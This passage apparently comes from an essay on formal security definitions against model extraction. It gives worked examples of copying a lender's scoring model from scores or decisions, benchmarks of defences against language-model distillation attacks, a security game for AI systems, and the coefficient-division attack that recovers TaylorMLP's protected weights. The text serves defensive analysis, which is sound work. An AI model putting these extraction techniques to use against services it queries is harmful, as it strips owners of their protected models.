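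Two of the remaining clauses prevent simpler tricks. An owner who didn't have to state the interface could test antidistillation sampling without prefilling and then sell a service that allows prefilling. If only a perfect copy counted as a win for the attacker, an owner could pass by hiding one odd answer where nobody would find it. Without the limit on the attacker's computing time, the definition would be too strict, because every defence that relies on cryptography would fail.

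### The lender's service in three forms

Suppose the attacker has a day of computing and 10,000 queries, which would have cost $1 at Amazon's 2016 price. They win by matching the lender's decisions on 99% of real applications. The lender wants to keep the advantage below ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the best attacker without the service wins one time in a million (an invented figure).

If the lender returns exact scores, it fails, because 21 answers are enough.

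The lender could instead cut each score to two decimals, so that 0.3578 becomes 0.35. Exact scores of 0.20 and 0.35 gave a first weight of 0.767. If those are cut scores, the attacker learns only that the weight lies between 0.71 and 0.81, though more queries would narrow this range. A score of 0.50 or more still means approval, so the attacker could also ignore the digits and run the label-only attack that Tramèr and colleagues tested. That attack took about 2,050 queries on average, so the lender fails again.

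About 20 more queries would then locate an application at which the displayed score changes from 0.59 to 0.60. The true score there is 0.6, so

w·x + β = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405

The attacker can use this equation to find the common scale of the weights, which decisions alone don't reveal. So cutting the scores doesn't even keep the exact probabilities secret.

If the lender returns only decisions, it still fails, because 2,050 queries are well within the budget.

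The lender can prove that it is secure against much smaller budgets. Suppose A sends q queries and receives yes/no answers. An attacker without the service can run A and make up the answers by tossing coins. The coins match all the true answers with probability 2^(−q), and in that case the copy is as good as A's. Therefore

Pr[A wins] ≤ 2^q × max over B of Pr[B wins]

With 13 queries, A wins at most 8,192 times in a million, which is less than 1%. If the lender returns two decimals, each answer has 100 possible values, so the same argument covers only two queries. These limits apply to all accounts combined. A broker who handles 50 applications a week would reach the limit of 13 on the second day.

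The verdict can change if the attacker has a different goal, such as reproducing the lender's scores to within 0.01.

| What the lender returns | Proved secure up to | Known attack needs | Copying 99% of decisions, with 10,000 queries | Copying the scores, with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | No queries | 21 queries | Lender fails | Lender fails |
| Scores cut to two decimals | 2 queries | At most about 2,070 queries | Lender fails | Lender fails |
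| Decisions only | 13 queries | About 2,050 queries | Lender fails | Lender passes if nothing else reveals the scale |

The one pass is fragile because, if the lender's scores are accurate, an attacker with a few hundred loan outcomes could estimate the scale from how often approved applicants repay. The lender would also break its promise to customers if it had promised them scores and not just decisions.

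*Who Trained This Adapter?* (2026) found a similar trade-off when an attacker wanted to learn the type and size of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model. Rounding the scores left the leak essentially unchanged. When the service returned only labels, an attacker using ordinary answers did no better than chance, but the service's measured usefulness fell by 0.167.

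### When two defences can be ranked

One defence is better than another if, at the same level of service, it leaves the attacker with a smaller advantage at every budget. Sometimes we can show this without an experiment. Suppose two lenders each give a wrong decision 5% of the time. The first randomizes afresh for every query, while the second stores its first answer to each application and repeats it. A customer who sends each application once gets the same service from both. An attacker facing the first lender can record its first answer to each application and reuse that answer instead of asking again. Any attack on the second lender therefore also works on the first, so storing answers is at least as safe at every budget.

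Other pairs have no fixed order. Suppose one service makes random mistakes that an attacker can average out, while another tosses a coin for every answer in a region that contains 10% of inputs. Both are wrong 5% of the time. The invented figures below show the error of the best copy.

| Queries | Random mistakes everywhere | Coin tosses in one region |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6% |
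| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

An owner who can limit attackers to 500 queries should prefer random mistakes, while one who expects 10,000 queries should prefer the coin tosses. An average over the three budgets would hide this difference.

Changing the attacker's method can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, antidistillation sampling protected better than Product-of-Experts against a passive attacker and slightly worse against an adaptive one. The game avoids this problem because it measures security against the best attack within the budget, but experimenters can only try the attacks they know.

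In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against six attacks on language models. Antidistillation sampling weakened an attack that generates new questions using templates and follow-ups. It had little effect on an attack that trains directly on the original model's answers, or on one that trains on comparisons between those answers and the copy's. Trace rewriting weakened attacks less, but more consistently. In the game, stopping one attack does not improve a defence's security if another attack works just as well.

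More queries sometimes made the copies worse. When Liu and colleagues raised the query budget from 1,000 to 10,000, the accuracy of copies made by one attack, Model Leeching, fell sharply. In the game, a larger budget can't hurt an attacker, who can leave queries unused. An owner who saw only the result at 10,000 queries might think the service was safer than it was.

How well an attack does also depends on the goal. With 1,000 queries, copies made by Model Leeching averaged 61.05% on six tests of ability, almost the same as the best attack's 61.12%. But on a measure of how closely the copies' answers resembled the original model's, they scored 0.073, while the best attack scored 0.349. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained starting model, so it doesn't show how much any of the attacks improved on it.

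### A general formalism for AI systems

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define a security game for AI systems in general. They were responding to a familiar complaint, in this case that proposed methods for controlling what AI agents may do are hard to compare because they lack a shared formal foundation.

Their system has a learning phase and an answering phase. A rule φ decides whether an answer is valid, meaning correct, useful and harmless, given the user's prompt and its context. They accept that nobody can write φ as a program. A system is p-complete if, with no attacker present, its answers are valid with probability at least p. In the security game, a list of permissions determines whether the attacker may see the model, add training data, alter the context or send queries. The attacker wins by making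 the system give an invalid answer, and their advantage is

Adv = Pr[the answer is invalid] − (1 − p)

If a system gives valid answers 95% of the time and an attacker makes it fail 12% of the time, the advantage is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. The game also excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

This game has several parts that a definition of security against model extraction needs, including a guarantee for honest users, stated attacker powers and a baseline. But it doesn't cover copying. An attacker who copies the lender's model receives 21 valid answers and never wins the game. Changing φ wouldn't easily fix this, because φ applies to one answer at a time, while copying depends on all the answers together and on what the attacker does with them afterwards.

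Villa and colleagues also found a conflict between secrecy and usefulness. One strict definition of privacy lets the attacker supply all but one of the training examples and two candidates for the last one, and requires that the attacker be unable to tell which candidate the model learned from. They show that a classifier that meets this definition can't tell cats from dogs. One way to see why is to change the training labels one at a time. If no single change has a noticeable effect, changing all of them has almost none, so swapping every "cat" label for "dog" would barely change the classifier. Differential privacy avoids this by letting each record have a small but measurable effect.

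### Protected weights and TaylorMLP

Some owners want customers to run a model on their own computers without seeing its original weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, define what it would mean to release weights safely. The released version must give the same answers as the original, within a tolerance. They then define three games:

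- **Weight recovery:** the attacker sees the released version and tries to reconstruct the original weights.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker tries to produce the same answers with less computing than the released version needs. Some owners deliberately release a slow version.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker sees two sets of original weights and the released version of one of them, and guesses which set it came from.

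Security in either the efficient-inference game or the indistinguishability game provably implies security in the weight-recovery game. An attacker who can recover the weights can also win the efficient-inference game by running them at full speed, and the indistinguishability game by comparing them with the two candidates.

The definitions were tested on TaylorMLP, a method from *Taylor Unswift* (2024). It replaces some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding up multiples of powers of its input. The paper states that nobody can reconstruct the original weights from these coefficients.

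The attack divides one coefficient by another. Write W for a secret weight and A for the model's activation function, which everybody knows. Two of the published coefficients are

Θ₁ = W · A′(u)

Θ₂ = W · A″(u)/2

where u depends on another secret weight. Dividing removes W:

Θ₁/(2Θ₂) = A′(u)/A″(u)

The right side is a known function of u, so a computer can solve for u and then find W. For example, if A(u) were u³, then A′(u)/A″(u) would be u/2. Published coefficients of 60 and 30 would give 60/(2 × 30) = 1, so u = 2. Since A′(2) = 12, W = 60/12 = 5.

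Yang and colleagues recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights in six models, counting a weight as recovered if its error was below 1%. The attack on the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and cost an estimated $0.22.

The definitions gave the attack a precise target, although the algebra would have worked without them and the original claim was already clear enough to refute. The original evaluation measured accuracy and speed and included an argument that customers couldn't usefully retrain the released version, but it didn't include a security goal that anyone could try to prove.

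An attacker could query the released version at home and distil it into a faster model, but Yang and colleagues exclude this from the efficient-inference game by allowing the attacker less computing than a single run of the released version. A scheme could therefore satisfy their definition and still permit copying through ordinary answers. The same limit complicates their proof that efficient-inference security implies weight-recovery security, because an attacker who spends ten minutes recovering the weights may save time only after many answers. A more realistic limit would apply to the total computing used over many answers.

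### One definition or several

An owner might object that no single definition can serve a hospital, a spam filter and a company that sells a general language model. The ten defences in Liu and colleagues' benchmark support this objection because they have four different aims: making copies worse, detecting suspicious queries, leaving a mark that a copy inherits, and recognising a copy by its behaviour. Liu and colleagues measured each aim separately and declined to combine them into one score. A perfect watermark would fail the game because it would leave the attacker's advantage unchanged, even though it did what its owner wanted.

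Encryption also has a family of definitions, and cryptographers have worked out many of the relations between them. A scheme that is secure against attackers who can have other messages decrypted is also secure against attackers who can't, but the reverse isn't always true. Several versions of the extraction game are related in similar ways. A defence that is secure against 10,000 queries is also secure against 1,000. A service that is secure when it returns scores is also secure when it returns only the decisions those scores imply, because an attacker can work out the decisions from the scores.

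The choice of baseline follows the same pattern. If a service gives an attacker little advantage over no access, it also gives little advantage over random examples, because the examples can only raise the baseline. The reverse is false, since the lender that returns exact scores meets the definition when the baseline is random examples, even though any customer can copy its model.

Owners also need to know what happens when they combine defences. Zhou and colleagues proved that combining two scrambling steps makes a model no easier to extract than either step alone, provided that someone who sees the result of either step could generate everything the combination reveals. Without some such condition, one defence might undo another, for example by subtracting the noise the other added. Villa and colleagues have a comparable theorem for a model and a filter that checks its answers. If each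 is complete and secure for its own requirement, the pair is complete and secure for both.

Designers of encryption schemes can aim for a strong definition because practical schemes meet it. But no useful prediction service can prevent an attacker with unlimited queries from copying it, so every owner has to settle for a weaker definition and may be tempted to choose one the service already meets. The lender, for example, could truthfully advertise security against 13 queries. Customers and investors could judge such a claim only if it came with the values of Q, R, δ and ε, and it would be more convincing if someone other than the owner had chosen them before the tests.
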